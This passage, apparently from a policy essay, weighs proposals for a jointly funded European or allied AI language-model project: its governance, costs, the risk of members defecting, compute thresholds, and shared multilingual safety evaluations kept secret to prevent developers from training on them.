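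| Control | A company with a member organisation from each country | European Commission departments | Company-style leaders, with a senior official from each government |
| Safety | Avoids concentrating power in one country | Traceable data, impact assessments and a citizens' assembly for the language model | Officials pass on governments' safety and security requirements |

The aircraft comparison is useful because Airbus had customers who needed planes. Tan and colleagues criticise today's national laboratories for producing models that hardly anyone uses, and want the new company to start by building demand for existing models. They would share the expensive initial training and let each country adapt the result to its own language. This avoids Eurotra's worst problem, since a poor Danish adaptation would not break the Spanish one. But the same problem could return if different countries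 supplied different parts of the initial training, as Tan and colleagues also suggest. They recommend starting with four laboratories instead of twenty, which would disappoint most of the governments they hope to recruit.

CLAIRE, a European network of AI researchers, estimated that a "CERN for AI" would cost €100 billion, or nearly €17 billion a year, compared with about €12 million a year for OpenEuroLLM. CEPS therefore proposed the language model as a quicker and much cheaper step. The proposal's safety provisions emphasise transparency and public participation more than the tests for severe risks that a frontier model would need.

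Leicht worries most that members would leave. Washington could offer one of them data centres and an exemption from export controls, so Leicht wants countries to commit most of their money and staff irreversibly. Leicht doubts that Japan, South Korea or the UK would reliably join at present, given their ties to the United States, whereas Tan and colleagues count on all three.

Pooling would reduce the number of developers that must agree, but it would not necessarily make the world safer. A modest joint model could still avoid the heavier European duties, since the combined training compute of Apertus, EuroLLM-22B and Prelude is below 10²⁵ FLOP. A successful frontier project would have those duties, but it would add a third major competitor alongside the United States and China, and its owners would be the governments that regulate it.

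Sharing tests would cost far less than sharing a model. A small team can follow the network's method for a full set in a new language, which requires translating 699 prompts and reviewing 1,398 answers from two models. The institutes have published their prompts, so any national developer can run them before a release, but developers can also train on them. The network would need to keep a second set secret and score the answers itself, as NIST did with speech recordings in the 1980s, and governments would have to make developers submit their models in time for testing.
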